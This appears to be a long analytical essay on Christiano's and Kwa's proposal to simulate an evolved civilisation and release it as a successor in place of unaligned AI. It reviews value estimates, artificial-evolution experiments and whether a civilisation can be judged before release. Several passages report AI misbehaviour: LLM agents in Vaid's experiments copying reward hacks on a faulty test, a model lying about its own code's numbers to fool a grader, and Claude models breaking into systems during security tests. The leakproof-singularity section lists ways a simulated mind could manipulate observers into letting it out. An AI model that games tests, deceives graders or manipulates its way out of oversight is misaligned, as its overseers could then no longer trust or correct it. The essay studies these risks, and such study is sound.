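For Christiano's purposes, what a species would do with the galaxies matters more than how it would treat humans. A species could be ruthless towards humans and still fill space with families, music and jokes. Evidence from other animals is more encouraging on this point, since attachment and play have appeared in many lineages, but it doesn't show what any of those animals would do with a galaxy.

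### Variation among human cultures

Human values can vary widely even when genes hardly change. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, the average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Most large societies once permitted slavery, and almost every government now forbids it. In a comment on Hanson's *On Evolved Values*, a reader argues that culture has varied more widely than genes, and much faster than evolution can explain.

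A simulation could copy human biology perfectly and still produce people with values we dislike. When the operators choose to stop the simulation could also matter a great deal, because a century can change a society's morals.

A small moral disagreement could matter enormously on a cosmic scale. A reader of Kwa's post gave the example of whether simulated human minds matter morally. People who think they do might fill the universe with computers running a virtual utopia. To people who think they don't, that future would contain no humans, only worthless machines. Both views exist among readers of the same website, who have very similar educations and interests. If each side regards the other's ideal future as a disaster, a future chosen by some humans may be worth less than half as much to other humans as the one their own CEV would produce, and a future chosen by elephants is even less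 likely to reach half.

Perhaps these disagreements would disappear with enough reflection. One participant in the 2022 discussion of Soares's estimates predicted that extrapolating the wishes of a single brain would give the same answers as extrapolating everybody's, partly because a person with the resources of whole galaxies would soon satisfy any selfish desires and could spend the rest on others. This reasoning is plausible for disagreements about money, but it doesn't help settle whether a simulated mind is anybody at all.

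Hanson also argued that although maximising reproduction might happen to promote other values we want in certain conditions, those conditions may be hard to maintain for long, and the values they support may drift. A civilisation that looks admirable when the operators stop the simulation may therefore be admirable only temporarily.

### What Soares and others guessed in 2022

With so little evidence, several people have given estimates based on intuition. Soares gave the most detailed set in 2022, when his colleague Rob Bensinger asked how likely each of seven grades of outcome was in various scenarios. Bensinger's grades ranged from "Strong Utopia", which achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value, to "Strong Dystopia", which is about as bad as physics allows. Soares's odds were rough and not derived from a model. He called them "ass numbers" and said that more thought might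 change them.

The table converts his odds to percentages and combines some of the grades. "Pretty good" means at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. The two middle columns cover futures worse than this but no worse than an empty universe.

| Who shapes the future | Pretty good or better | Mediocre, with much conscious experience | Mediocre, with little or none | Worse than an empty universe |
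|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | about 100% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Humans who never build superintelligence, if nobody else takes over | 85% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| A random alien species with aligned superintelligence | 46% | 22% | 27% | 5% |
| Misaligned AI | about 0% | 10% | 90% | about 0% |

Soares clearly preferred aliens to misaligned AI, but he suspected that a future run by random aliens would lose "orders of magnitude" of value compared with one run by humans who never built superintelligence. Losing two orders of magnitude would leave 1%, far below the 50% that Kwa had heard from people at the same institute and the 90% that Christiano's wager requires. Kwa's figure was for aliens from an environment similar to ours, so it isn't exactly comparable with Soares's guess, but the gap still suggests that people with very similar views about AI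 had no settled opinion about aliens.

Soares's figures for aliens also assume that they have already solved alignment. A civilisation released before it builds advanced AI would still have to solve it. Soares made a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If he is right, the chance of a pretty good future or better falls from 46% to about 30%.

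Soares's reasons for preferring aliens to misaligned AI bear on Kwa's plan. He thought evolution was more likely than AI training to produce values that overlap with ours. Evolution has to fit the instructions for a brain into a small genome, and it selects for whatever leaves the most descendants. Species have also been through periods when their societies nearly failed. AI developers instead train directly for whatever makes the system capable soonest. But Soares didn't think developers could get the same benefit by imitating evolution. If they put many AIs in a pen and rewarded them for multiplying, he expected the AIs to kill everyone and to come almost no closer to the average alien's values. The AIs would have the wrong architecture, and the developers would probably have built the pen wrong too.

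People who responded to Soares's estimates differed from him by large margins. One gave a 30% chance that a future under misaligned AI would be worse than an empty universe, while Soares gave less than 0.5%. They reasoned that developers often train AI on goals connected with humans, such as predicting what people will do, and that an AI could pursue a distorted version of such a goal in ways that create suffering. Another participant thought that even 1% of the possible value would be very hard to get by accident, comparing it to finding the first 999 digits of a 1,000-digit combination.

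Another respondent's estimates depended mainly on how value grows with resources. Assuming value grows without limit, the respondent gave Strong Utopia less than a 1% chance in any scenario, including aligned AI. Assuming a modest number of contented minds is already nearly as good as possible, the respondent thought the chance was probably above 10%, even for misaligned AI. One sceptic dismissed the exercise as no better than fan fiction. That seems too harsh, because readers can at least see from the estimates where people disagree, but the estimates are not measurements.

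Christiano guessed that good successors could recover 25% of the value lost to unaligned AI. For example, if there is a 40% chance that unaligned AI takes over and everything is then lost, the future is worth 0.6 on average, and recovering a quarter of the loss would raise it to 0.7. This guess is compatible with Soares's view that a random misaligned AI would achieve almost nothing, because Christiano was talking about AIs that somebody had chosen for their values. He also gave a wide range, which includes nearly everyone else's opinion.

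The case for aliens also depends on what they would replace. If an unaligned AI's future is worth nothing, replacing it with an alien future worth 0.5 gains 0.5. If the AI's future is worth 0.3, the gain is only 0.2. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that the usual picture of AIs with "random" preferences, or preferences very unlike ours, is only a stereotype. If so, replacing unaligned AIs with evolved aliens gains less.

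Another reader asked why anyone who wanted alien company would leave the choice of aliens to luck. Humans could build aligned AI first, simulate the evolution of many species, befriend the ones they liked and give them a sizeable share of the galaxies. This would keep much of the appeal of evolved minds without risking the future on one species. But humans would first have to solve AI alignment, the problem Christiano's scheme is meant to avoid.

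### The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis

A series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 set out the *Civ-Similarity Hypothesis*, that a space-faring civilisation descended from humans has a similar expected value to one descended from aliens. The main argument is that nobody can predict what our descendants or an alien species' descendants would do with the galaxies, so without evidence that humans are unusual, we should assume that we are typical. It would take strong evidence to move us far from that assumption.

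The series supports this with an account of which aliens matter most. It considers only the people with the most influence over what a civilisation becomes, perhaps ten individuals or perhaps 10,000, and gives more weight to civilisations that will control more resources. To get into that position, they have to come out ahead in a sequence of contests:

- Their kind of life has to be one that spreads and develops quickly, which probably means carbon and water.
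- Their planet has to be suitable, neither too small to hold an atmosphere nor so large that its winds and gravity prevent complex animals.
- Their species has to dominate the planet, which favours large brains and social life.
- Their region, country and company each have to get ahead of the competition.
- They themselves have to gain influence over the first superintelligent AIs.

Each contest removes some possibilities, so the winners should resemble one another more than a random collection of aliens would. Similar pressures may also have given them similar experiences. Hunger, for example, should be unpleasant for any animal that has to eat.

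The post that describes these contests says that it doesn't review the arguments against its conclusion. One weakness is that people who win contests for power need not have good values. The post predicts that they will be intelligent, ambitious and good at working with others, but many of history's conquerors were too. The argument also applies only partly to a simulated civilisation, because the operators stop it before the last contests are over and give it a planet that it did not have to win.

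A critic on the forum found the hypothesis implausible because people can influence what humanity does but can't influence distant aliens. The reply was that the hypothesis is about the average value of each kind of future, not how much anybody can change it. That answers the logical objection, but influence still matters when making a decision, because two futures can have the same expected value today while only one of them can be improved. Operators would have some influence over a simulated civilisation, since they could reject it, but they would lose that influence when they handed over control.

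Even if the hypothesis is true and human and alien futures are worth the same on average, exchanging one for the other gains nothing. Handing over control has to bring some other benefit, such as a lower risk of misaligned AI, or rely on a test that picks out better civilisations than average.

The series also implies that extinction would lose less value. It estimates that other civilisations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources that humanity would have used, though the estimate relies on a version of evidential decision theory, which treats our own choices as evidence about what similar civilisations do. Suppose an average civilisation's future is worth 0.5 on Christiano's scale. Extinction is then worth 0.84 × 0.5, or 0.42, instead of zero. A 10% chance of extinction with a 90% chance of aligned AI is worth about 0.94 instead of 0.9, so someone who accepts these posts should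 expect more from a successor before handing over the planet.

### Byrnes's objection

In a comment on Kwa's post, Byrnes wrote that training competitiveness probably made the plan irrelevant. He also thought the plan could be called a success only by a very low standard, such as the evolved minds being no worse than a "hot-tempered psycho human who grew up on an alien planet". If that standard is good enough, he wrote, he was fairly optimistic about meeting it without evolution.

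Readers of the post suggested some easier methods. One suggested starting from the human genome and simulating a person growing up, which would avoid having to evolve anything. Another proposed training agents for a few cooperative attitudes: a preference for solutions that benefit everybody, a dislike of betrayal, the golden rule, and respect for weaker creatures. This reader expected the first three to emerge from repeated games among many agents, but not respect for weaker creatures, which have nothing to offer in return. The designers might encourage it by making each agent choose its behaviour before learning whether it will play the next round as a human or an animal. A sense of beauty would be harder to produce, but an AI that cared about us might protect beautiful things simply because we value them.

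Kwa could answer that evolution is the only process known to have produced human values, and that the easier methods might all fail. That is a good reason to prefer a complete rerun of human evolution, but such a rerun is infeasible. It is a much weaker reason to prefer his shortened version, which, like the easier methods, has never produced human values.

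## What experiments with simulated populations have shown

No experiment has produced a civilisation by simulated evolution. The nearest attempts have evolved programs a few dozen instructions long, or neural networks that steer simple agents around a grid. Other researchers leave evolution out and study how cooperation arises among programs that learn, or how language models behave in groups. These experiments still bear on some of what Christiano and Kwa had to assume.

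### Evolving a complex function in Avida

Avida is a virtual world full of short programs that copy themselves, with occasional mistakes. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how evolution builds something complicated. Each population started as 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could only reproduce. A program that computed any of nine logical functions got extra computer time, so it reproduced faster. The easiest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU marks the positions where two strings of binary digits agree.

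After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. The researchers ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it, even though they tried about 75% more programs on average. Evolution could reach EQU only by building on simpler functions that were already useful, but it didn't need any particular one of them. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU.

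The routes to EQU ranged from 51 to 721 genetic changes. In one population, the last mutation before EQU appeared had more than halved the program's fitness, yet EQU vanished when the researchers undid that mutation.

This is mildly encouraging for Kwa, who needs different histories to arrive at similar values, though the experiment showed this only for logic. But the researchers created the intermediate steps themselves by choosing which functions to reward. Nobody knows which intermediate steps towards a civilisation bring an advantage, or whether some of them are missing on most planets.

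Even with every reward in place, a population had only a 46% chance of evolving EQU in the time allowed. If a run needed ten steps of that difficulty in a row, only about one run in 2,400 would succeed. Operators could avoid most of this waste by saving a copy of the world after each success and restarting from there, provided they could recognise a success. The ten steps would then take about 22 single-step attempts on average.

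### Why artificial evolution tends to stall

Avida and an older system, Tierra, produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but they "ultimately peter out", as *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* puts it. *Digital Genesis* (2015) describes the same pattern in many other systems, where a burst of interesting activity is followed by a nearly stable state in which nothing qualitatively new appears. These systems lack *open-ended evolution*, roughly the continuing production of new adaptations with no upper limit. Researchers still disagree about the exact definition, and according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), some proposed measures make sense only in Avida.

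Evolution probably stalls partly because the organisms run out of useful things to do. Once an Avida program computes all nine functions, it can improve only by copying itself more efficiently. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) argues that open-ended evolution needs a medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of individuals and interactions. It also points out that Tierra and Avida protect each organism's memory from the others, so organisms never have to maintain themselves as living things do.

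The experiments may also be too small. An Avida run executes about 10 billion instructions, and Cotra's estimate of the computation in animal evolution is about 10³¹ times as large. Evolution on Earth would have used as much computation as an Avida run in its first moments. The stalling is therefore weak evidence about what a full simulation would do.

Getting evolution started seems to be the easy part. *Computational Life*, a 2024 paper from Google and the University of Chicago, describes a "soup" of random programs that run in pairs and can rewrite each other. Self-copying programs tended to appear, although nobody rewarded them for copying. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) later found that one version of the soup went through about 5 million programs, on average, before the first self-copier appeared. When they instead picked instructions at random from a well-chosen mix,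 they found one after only 94,000 programs. Interactions between programs mattered mainly because they let self-copiers spread.

### Whether the newest systems keep going

Several recent systems keep producing novelty, though their complexity often stops growing or grows in a disappointing way. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) describes a model in which an organism is a connected clump of coloured cells on a grid. A fixed formula gives each clump an arbitrary score, and the clump with the higher score copies itself over its rival. Since a clump can be any size, evolution never runs out of possible organisms.

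On grids up to 300 cells wide, the average clump stayed at two or three cells for 20,000 steps, even as new patterns kept appearing. On grids at least 320 cells wide, between 50% and 70% of the runs at each size ended with runaway growth, in which one structure reached tens of thousands of cells and monopolised reproduction. Its advantage came from its size rather than a better score. The computer chose contestants by picking cells at random, so large clumps entered more contests and got more chances to copy themselves. Only the edges of the small grids had prevented this, by cutting off growing clumps. With opposite edges joined, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, including on small grids.

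A bigger world can give one organism more room to take over. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that larger and longer Flow-Lenia simulations contained more complexity in total, but less per cell and per step. Operators therefore can't assume that more computing power will give them a proportionately more complex simulated planet.

In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) put 512 agents on a grid of simulated chemicals and gradually removed the score that had rewarded them for gathering energy. Evolution continued in seven of 12 runs, but the complexity of the agents' behaviour levelled off in all seven. Letting agents alter their surroundings by releasing a chemical made no difference in 20 runs of 50,000 generations each. The way genes describe an organism may matter more than this ability.

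Sharma then replaced the fixed genetic alphabet with one in which mutations could add new parts to an agent's neural network. In a later version, the network grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations, while a run capped at 52 nodes stagnated after 1,200. This is the most direct evidence here that a system can get past its ceiling, but it comes from only a few runs, and most of the detailed tests used a single random seed. Sharma could delete 80% of the large network's connections before performance collapsed. She takes the sudden collapse as a sign that computation is spread across many parts of the network, but it could also mean that much of the network was spare.

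Competition can also keep evolution going. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a virtual computer. Each new program had to beat all the earlier champions. Over many rounds, the champions got better at beating a wide range of opponents, and independent runs converged on similar behaviour. In comparison, each program evolved against a single opponent beat only about 28% of a set of human-designed programs.

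The convergence here was on a way of winning fights rather than on values, and the language model had learned about programming from humans. Convergence on values would be useful for Christiano's purposes, because the operators could then learn a lot about one simulated civilisation by studying another.

*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the proposal in its aims. Its goal was to recreate the evolution of human intelligence without simulating physics or chemistry. Its agents have neural networks that mutate between generations, and they can eat, reproduce, send messages, change the land and program robots. The researchers proved that the robots could in principle carry out any computation, so the simulated world itself does not impose a low limit on technology.

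In a run of about 65,000 steps on one chip, 128 agents and 32 robots developed rudimentary farming. The agents built a diagonal strip of fertile land and travelled along it, while the robots helped make it productive. Messages also began to influence the agents' actions more. Later the strip collapsed and energy use fell. In runs with 256 agents, the population went through booms and then exhausted its main source of food. Lu and colleagues warn that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions.

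Intelligent agents might still never accumulate much technology. In the model from *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025), technology grows without limit only past a critical threshold. At some settings, this growth is very rare and starts late. A society with simple technology may lack the resources to discover that a more complex version would be better. If real societies behave like this, operators could evolve intelligent animals and then have to wait a very long time for a civilisation.

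The work of 2025 and 2026 therefore weakens the claim that artificial evolution must stall. But the most complex organisms it has produced still have nothing like a culture or a moral outlook to examine, so a simulated civilisation is not noticeably closer.

### Cooperation among learning agents

A reader of Kwa's post suggested that cooperative values might emerge from repeated games, and researchers have been testing a simpler version of this idea. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. Several of these programs play a *sequential social dilemma*, a game of many moves in which each player can gain at the others' expense but everyone does badly if they all do so.

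Selfish learners often settle on defection even when cooperation would leave them better off. Joel Leibo and colleagues showed this happening among independent learners in 2017, as *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) recounts.

Repeated meetings can sustain cooperation if the players care enough about the future. Suppose each of two players earns 3 per round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Both cooperate until someone defects, and after that they defect for ever. Defecting first gains a player 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. If the player values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to 2*d* / (1 − *d*). This is at least 2 when *d* is 0.5 or more, so a player that patient does at least as well by cooperating.

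It is harder to show that players will learn to do this by trial and error. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which they do, and finds that selfish learners can come to cooperate when they value the future over short-term temptation. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) addresses the still-open question of how an agent that learns only from its own reward can both avoid exploitation and persuade a defector to cooperate.

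Cooperation of this kind depends on retaliation. If the victim can't retaliate, a player loses nothing later by defecting, so defecting is the better choice however patient the player is. Humans would be in the victim's position after handing over control.

To get something more like kindness, researchers usually give each agent a *social preference*, an extra term in its reward that depends on how others are doing. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) tested how much of this has to be built in, using a toy world that imitates an experiment on monkeys. One agent had food and could share it with a needy partner. Agents that looked after only their own bodies didn't learn to share, even when they could observe the partner's internal state directly. They shared only when the partner's state affected their own. The findings are preliminary, but they illustrate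 how a civilisation could understand our suffering without caring about it.

Agents may not need direct access to one another's feelings, however. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents use their own experience to estimate how well others are doing from what they can see. The researchers tested this in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a shared river. Agents that disliked inequality and estimated the others' rewards produced more than agents that could see the true rewards, and the worst-off agent ended up with more than twice as much. Still, the agents disliked inequality because the designers had built that in.

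Evolution, rather than a designer, could supply that preference. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) proposes evolving a small neural network that adds to each agent's reward, but it cites the theoretical prediction that altruism won't evolve this way if agents meet entirely at random. So somebody still has to arrange who meets whom, much as Kwa's designers would have to know which features of our ancestors' lives mattered.

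These results support part of the reader's suggestion, because they show that researchers can produce cooperative behaviour with few resources and without simulating a planet. They also support Byrnes's view that easier methods could meet a low standard. But the agents know only their game, so even those that share apples in it have no views about what should fill a galaxy.

### Societies of language models

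In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 language-model agents in a small virtual town. They gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agents spread the invitations, asked one another on dates and turned up together. The result was striking at the time, and later work has simulated larger societies under harder conditions.

*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, ran groups of ten to more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took on specialised jobs, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion.

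*TerraLingua* (2026) added scarcity and death, which the 2023 town had lacked. Its runs began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and lasted up to 3,000 steps. No agent could live for more than 100 steps, so a society could survive only through its descendants. Agents had to find food, and they could reproduce and leave written notes that outlasted them. They developed cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government, and later notes built on earlier ones. In one run, some agents wrote threatening notes that ordered "all beings" to report to command hubs. Other agents responded with manifestos for freedom, after which more threats appeared.

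The agents may not have invented this political behaviour themselves, because the underlying models had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including many manifestos. The models' makers had also tuned them to be cooperative, and TerraLingua gave agents traits such as dominance partly to offset this. The main observer, an "AI Anthropologist" that sorted and interpreted the agents' behaviour, was also a language model.

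Older social simulations had a related problem. In Sugarscape, a simulated society that predates language models, agents can form ethnic groups, set up borders and trade across them. Researchers get these results by adding abilities to the agents and terms to the agents' goals, according to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025).

Language-model societies provide very little evidence about what an independently evolved civilisation would value. TerraLingua's agents express many values, but these come from humans. JaxLife's agents avoid this problem because they have no human culture, but they are too simple to have recognisable values. No existing experiment has agents that are both independent of human culture and sophisticated enough to answer the question.

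But borrowing from human writing may be an advantage for someone who just wants a successor with human concerns. Training on that writing takes far less computation than simulating evolution, and the resulting model at least has concepts of friendship and novelty, though it may or may not care about them.

### How cheating spread between agents

We can learn more about how groups behave from language-model societies. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that detected the test and returned the answer needed to pass. An honest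 agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

Some agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all run with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from teammates (working alone) | 7% |
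| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. In teams told that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to read. In teams that weren't told this, 4 of 68 agents (6%) did.

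Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater in each network and did not label anyone's work. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only reached 12% when they gave warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

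Vaid expected the agents to conform because they had learned from human text and developers had trained them to produce work that people approve of. Many agents did mention the acceptance when explaining why they cheated. Some agents may have copied the cheat simply because it showed them code that worked. Neither explanation implies that an alien society would behave the same way. It might be more or less conformist than ours.

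Not all language models behave like this, either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain why models differ.

The experiments expose a weakness in Christiano's smaller test, which simulates only individuals and small groups. An operator who watched Vaid's agents one at a time would have seen a cheating rate of 7% and might have judged them fairly trustworthy. Nearly all of the same agents cheated once they saw a colleague get away with it. A released civilisation could lose its caution about AI in a similar way if one laboratory took a forbidden shortcut and the others saw it succeed.

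## Whether a civilisation could be judged before its release

Before releasing a civilisation, the operators need to know how the whole society will act once it has real power over another planet. They can study its history to see how its strong countries treated weak ones. But at the hand-over its people will learn that their world was a simulation and that they can think far faster than their hosts, and nothing in their history will show how they will react.

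Christiano's test is less demanding because it concerns a single decision, whether the society would give control to a suitable simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction. The operators can stage that decision in advance.

### Staging the decision

The operators can run the decision many times. They save a copy of the simulated world shortly before its government has to choose, change something such as the leader's health or the state of the economy, and let it run. Then they return to the saved copy and change something else. The people remember nothing of the earlier runs, so they always face the question for the first time. If the government chooses to hand over control in 70 of 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 61% and 79%. That margin allows only for chance, and a flaw in the staging could bias all 100 runs in the same direction.

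Rerunning a whole planet takes a lot of compute, so Christiano suggested simulating only the people whose choices matter. He thought that if the simulated people were human, the operators could predict what the modern world would do without ever running more than 100,000 of them. Simulating 100,000 people for a month would take about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on Cotra's figure for a human brain. That is a little over a quarter of what OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra.

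Choosing the 100,000 is harder. On Earth, the operators would include presidents and the heads of AI laboratories, but they might forget a popular preacher or the owner of a television network. In an alien society, they would have to understand who influences whom before they could safely leave anybody out. They would also have to keep close colleagues together, because Vaid's agents readily copied one another's cheating.

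The people must also believe that their own simulation has succeeded, so the operators have to fake its results. The operators can vary these results too. One report might describe gentle creatures much like the people themselves, and another might describe creatures that the people find repulsive but that would clearly release others. A society that releases only the creatures that resemble it may just be fond of its own kind.

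The aliens whom Christiano proposed to recruit as interpreters would know far more about their society than any outside observer, but they would also know that their people's release might depend on their answers. The operators could interview several copies of the same person separately and compare their answers, but identical copies might well think of the same lie. They would learn more by asking about decisions whose outcome they already know from running the simulation, and trusting the interpreters who get those right.

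### Whether prediction is as hard as alignment

All these methods predict what an alien society would do in a situation the operators can't fully reproduce. The commenter raised this objection when suggesting that the task might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano asked whether the difficult part was supposed to be understanding what the aliens were doing at all, catching them if they had realised they were in a simulation and were hiding that they knew, or judging whether their behaviour counted as running the scheme.

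Prediction looks easier than alignment in one respect. To align an AI, its makers have to give it the right aims in every situation it will meet, including ones nobody has thought of. Christiano's operators only have to predict one decision, and they can throw away any civilisation they find confusing. But they need to be very accurate, and they can't learn from a mistaken release because they will no longer be in charge.

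Christiano was confident mainly because the aliens would be no smarter than we are and the operators could watch them. But a million people running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through a billion years of experience in a calendar year, so following each of them closely would take a billion human observers. Slowing the simulation to normal speed would reduce that to a million observers, but a 20-year project inside the simulation would then take 20 years outside it. In practice, the operators would need machines to do most of the watching.

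Companies that develop AI already have to monitor its behaviour on a large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them through an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which turned up nothing else as serious. Large-scale monitoring can therefore work, but the first search missed a break-in and the later one relied on Claude itself. Operators who don't trust advanced AI would have to decide how much to trust an AI observer.

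An observer can also see bad behaviour and misread it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described checking some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong, but peralice looked more closely and found that the model had lied about the numbers in its own code. An AI project may be as easy to recognise from outside as Christiano thought, but a government's sincerity is harder to judge.

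### How often a good test would be wrong

Suppose 10% of civilisations are nice, and a test passes 90% of the nice ones and 5% of the mean ones. Out of 1,000 civilisations, 90 of the 100 nice ones and 45 of the 900 mean ones would pass. That is 135 in total, or about one in seven, and a civilisation that passes has a two-thirds chance of being nice.

The test passes only 5% of mean civilisations, but a third of the civilisations it passes are mean, because mean civilisations far outnumber nice ones. If only 1% of civilisations were nice, just 15% of those that passed would be. Christiano thought that the rarity of nice civilisations mattered mainly for how much searching would be needed, which would be true if the test were perfect.

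The results get much worse if mean civilisations become better at passing:

| Share of mean civilisations that pass | Nice civilisations passed, out of 1,000 runs | Mean civilisations passed | Chance that a released civilisation is nice | Runs needed per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% | 10.1 |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 7.4 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 20% | 90 | 180 | 33% | 3.7 |
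| 50% | 90 | 450 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% | 1.1 |

The last column could easily mislead the operators. The worse the test, the sooner they find a civilisation to release, so they might conclude that nice civilisations are more common than they had feared.

If a nice civilisation's future is worth 1 and a mean one's is worth 0, reaching the 0.9 in Christiano's wager requires a test that passes at most about 1.1% of mean civilisations. To be 95% confident that a test is this strict, the operators would have to try it on about 270 civilisations they already knew were mean and find that none passed. It is hard to see how they would know which civilisations were mean, since the test is supposed to be how they find out.

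A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Requiring a civilisation to pass two such tests raises the chance that it is nice from 67% to 97%. But if half of the mean civilisations that pass do so because they know how to look nice and would pass any test, a second test raises the chance only to 78%. A third lowers it to 76%, because each extra test rejects some nice civilisations but none of these mean ones.

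Mean civilisations can't learn from one another's failures, because each run starts afresh. But after several expensive failures, the operators would be tempted to start new runs under conditions like those that had produced a pass. Doing so would inadvertently select for whatever passes the test, whether or not it is niceness.

A society could also work out that somebody might be judging it. Christiano's argument for causal decision theorists would then give it a motive to look nice, even if it planned to defect later. Deceiving the operators would be difficult, though, if the society couldn't tell the staged decision from a real one. If it planned to back out at the last moment and keep its planet, it would back out of the staged decision too, and the operators would see it.

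### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers calls an intelligence explosion that stays inside a virtual world a *leakproof singularity*. He concluded that it was impossible, or at least pointless, because a simulated mind is of no use to us unless it affects us, and at a minimum we have to observe it. Once we observe it, information has left the simulation and can change what we do. Since people control the exit, a mind that can influence them may be able to get out.

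How easily it could do so depends on what it knows:

- If it can talk to us, it can offer to cure diseases or end poverty, and point out how many people will die while we hesitate.
- If it can't talk to us but has read human writing, it can work out our psychology and behave in whatever way would make an observer let it out.
- If it has read nothing, it can still learn something about its designers from the way they designed its world.
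- Even if it finds no clues, it can consider the possibility that it has designers and act in ways that might appeal to them.

So the operators also have to stop information from getting in. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a summary of a talk Chalmers gave the year before his paper came out, adds that the simulated minds must not be able to see how we react to them, or they could learn to manipulate us. Christiano's operators can prevent this fairly well by restoring a saved copy after each experiment, because the people in the copy never see what the operators did. Interpreters would have to live in a separate copy, since talking to them breaks the rule against communication.

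Chalmers's argument is about superintelligence, and he still recommended virtual worlds for the stages before it. Christiano's aliens belong to those stages, so the argument doesn't show that they would talk their way out. It still matters to Christiano's plan, because the purpose of watching the aliens is to decide whether to release them. A society that suspected this could choose all its public behaviour to win release.

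The aliens would also have a good chance of suspecting that they were in a simulation. Chalmers imagined an "unintelligent design" movement inside the simulation that searches for flaws revealing the designers. Each shortcut the operators take could leave such a flaw. For example, if they evolve life under conditions that take little compute to simulate and then move it to a world with a fake fossil record, a geneticist might notice that the differences between living species don't match the dates of the fossils.

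Our own civilisation came up with the idea that it might be simulated without finding any flaws in a simulation. Bostrom published his simulation argument in 2003 and Christiano described his scheme in 2018, both before anyone had built advanced AI. Chalmers suggested that simulators might make their decision when the simulated minds start to design minds as intelligent as themselves. If the operators halted a society slightly before our stage, its members could therefore already have read their own versions of all three. Halting it 50 years earlier would probably avoid this, but then the operators would have to predict what its members' grandchildren would do.

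### Cannell's worlds without computers

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed testing AIs in worlds where this suspicion has little chance to arise. He expects engineers to build advanced AI on roughly the same principles as the brain, so it would learn most of what it knows from experience. An AI that grew up in a virtual world, like a video game's, would then know only what that world contains. If the world contained no computers and no writing about them, its inhabitants would have little reason to think they lived inside a computer.

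Cannell calls such a world a "simbox", short for simulation sandbox. The engineers watch how the inhabitants treat one another, and especially whether they make sacrifices to help others. The engineers then keep the designs that produce the most altruistic minds, improve them, and test the new versions in other worlds. "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Empowerment here means roughly the ability to shape one's own future. An AI that tries to increase other people's empowerment doesn't need to know exactly what they want.

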